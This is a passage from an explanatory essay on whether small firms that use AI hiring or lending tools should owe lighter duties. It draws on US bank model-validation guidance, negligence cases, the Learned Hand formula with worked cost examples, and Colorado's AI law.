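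All these rules make an adopter's records important. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. A dated note recording who reviewed a rejection, what they read and whether they changed the decision would be much better evidence.

### How bank supervisors scale the checking

US bank supervisors have long had to decide how much checking to expect from small institutions. Banks use models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on validating these models, or testing whether they are sound and suitable for their purpose. Under the guidance, people who didn't build a model should examine its design, monitor it and compare its predictions with what happened. The bank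 should consider at least once a year whether the existing validation is still sufficient. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should ask for the vendor's test results and check the model against the bank's own data.

The guidance allowed banks with a few simple models to do less. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017 but generally excluded banks with less than $1 billion in assets, unless their use of models was significant, complex or risky. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks, which it defined as those with up to $30 billion in assets, that they didn't have to validate every model every year. Its examiners would not criticize a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, as long as its choice was reasonable for its risks. The OCC was considering wider changes at the time, so the current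 guidance may differ.

A large bank with hundreds of models might employ a permanent validation team. A community bank that uses one vendor's model for 500 small loans a year might spend two days each year comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, and pay for a full validation only when the vendor changes the model.

A small bank still has to answer for its loans. In joint guidance from 2023, the three federal banking agencies said that using an outside vendor doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility. Federal law also entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons for the refusal, whatever the lender's size.

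This approach may not transfer easily to other businesses. Supervisors can let a community bank choose its own schedule partly because an examiner will later ask the bank to explain its choice, whereas nobody examines the retailer until something has gone wrong.

### Should a small firm owe less?

People who want duties to depend on a firm's means point to fixed costs. If an independent audit of a hiring tool costs $20,000, an employer with 900 applicants a year pays about $22 per applicant, while one with 90,000 pays 22 cents. Small firms may give up useful tools or use them without telling anyone, and large competitors gain an advantage. EU legislators accepted part of this argument when they softened the training duty, saying that it especially burdened smaller enterprises. Crenshaw similarly complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses.

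Opponents of exempting small firms argue that an applicant wrongly rejected by a 40-person shop loses the same wages as one wrongly rejected by a multinational, and she can't tell from the job advertisement how well the employer checks its software. An exemption would also leave many people unprotected, since US firms with fewer than 500 employees employ nearly half of private-sector workers.

The law of negligence mostly supports the opponents. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, because her inexperience didn't make the accident less harmful. Courts sometimes consider a defendant's means. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), an Australian case about a landowner whose tree caught fire after lightning struck it, the judges said the law should expect less of someone with few resources. But that landowner hadn't chosen the danger,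 whereas a shop that buys a hiring tool has chosen it and could read the applications instead.

Supporters of lighter duties can reply that the shop's tired managers may be no fairer than the software. That is a good reason not to ban the tool, but it doesn't settle who should pay when the tool is wrong. If the shop doesn't compensate the applicant, she bears the loss, though she had even less chance than the shop to prevent it. The case for lighter duties is therefore much stronger for procedures, such as audits and written policies, than for compensation.

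### Scaling duties by stakes

One compromise is to let the required care depend on how much harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version in 1947. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. The formula resembles the rule for deciding when to review an AI output, except that L must include other people's losses. It contains no term for the defendant's wealth.

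Suppose the $20,000 audit would prevent one wrongful rejection per 180 applicants, and each wrongful rejection costs the applicant $2,000. For the employer with 900 applicants, the audit would prevent five wrongful rejections, worth $10,000, so the formula wouldn't require it. For the employer with 90,000 applicants, it would prevent 500, worth $1 million, so the formula would require it. The small employer owes less here because fewer people are at risk, and it would owe no more if it were rich.

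The result changes if employers share the cost of the audit. If 40 small employers use the same tool, each pays $500, and the audit still prevents $10,000 of harm at each one. This is an argument for giving vendors the duties with high fixed costs and giving adopters the checks that require knowledge of the individual case. Colorado's law partly follows this division by requiring developers to document a product's limits and report important changes, while employers handle notices and reviews.

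Laws based on the stakes of a decision have to define those stakes, and broad categories are a crude way to do it. Colorado's law covers a rejection for a weekend job but not a company's refusal to refund a $4,000 sofa. These laws also give little relief to a small firm that makes decisions in a covered area, so lawmakers add other help, such as Colorado's 60 days to fix a violation or the evidentiary benefit that Connecticut offers companies with verified products. A grace period works well when a firm has failed to give a notice, but it doesn't help an applicant who has already been rejected.

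Human review on request is easier for small firms because its cost rises with the number of decisions. Suppose 5% of rejected applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes at $30 an hour. The retailer rejects 894 of its 900 applicants a year, so it would do about 45 reviews for $450. An employer 100 times as large would spend about $45,000, which is also 50 cents per applicant. At that price, the retailer would struggle to argue that reviewing rejections wasn't commercially reasonable.
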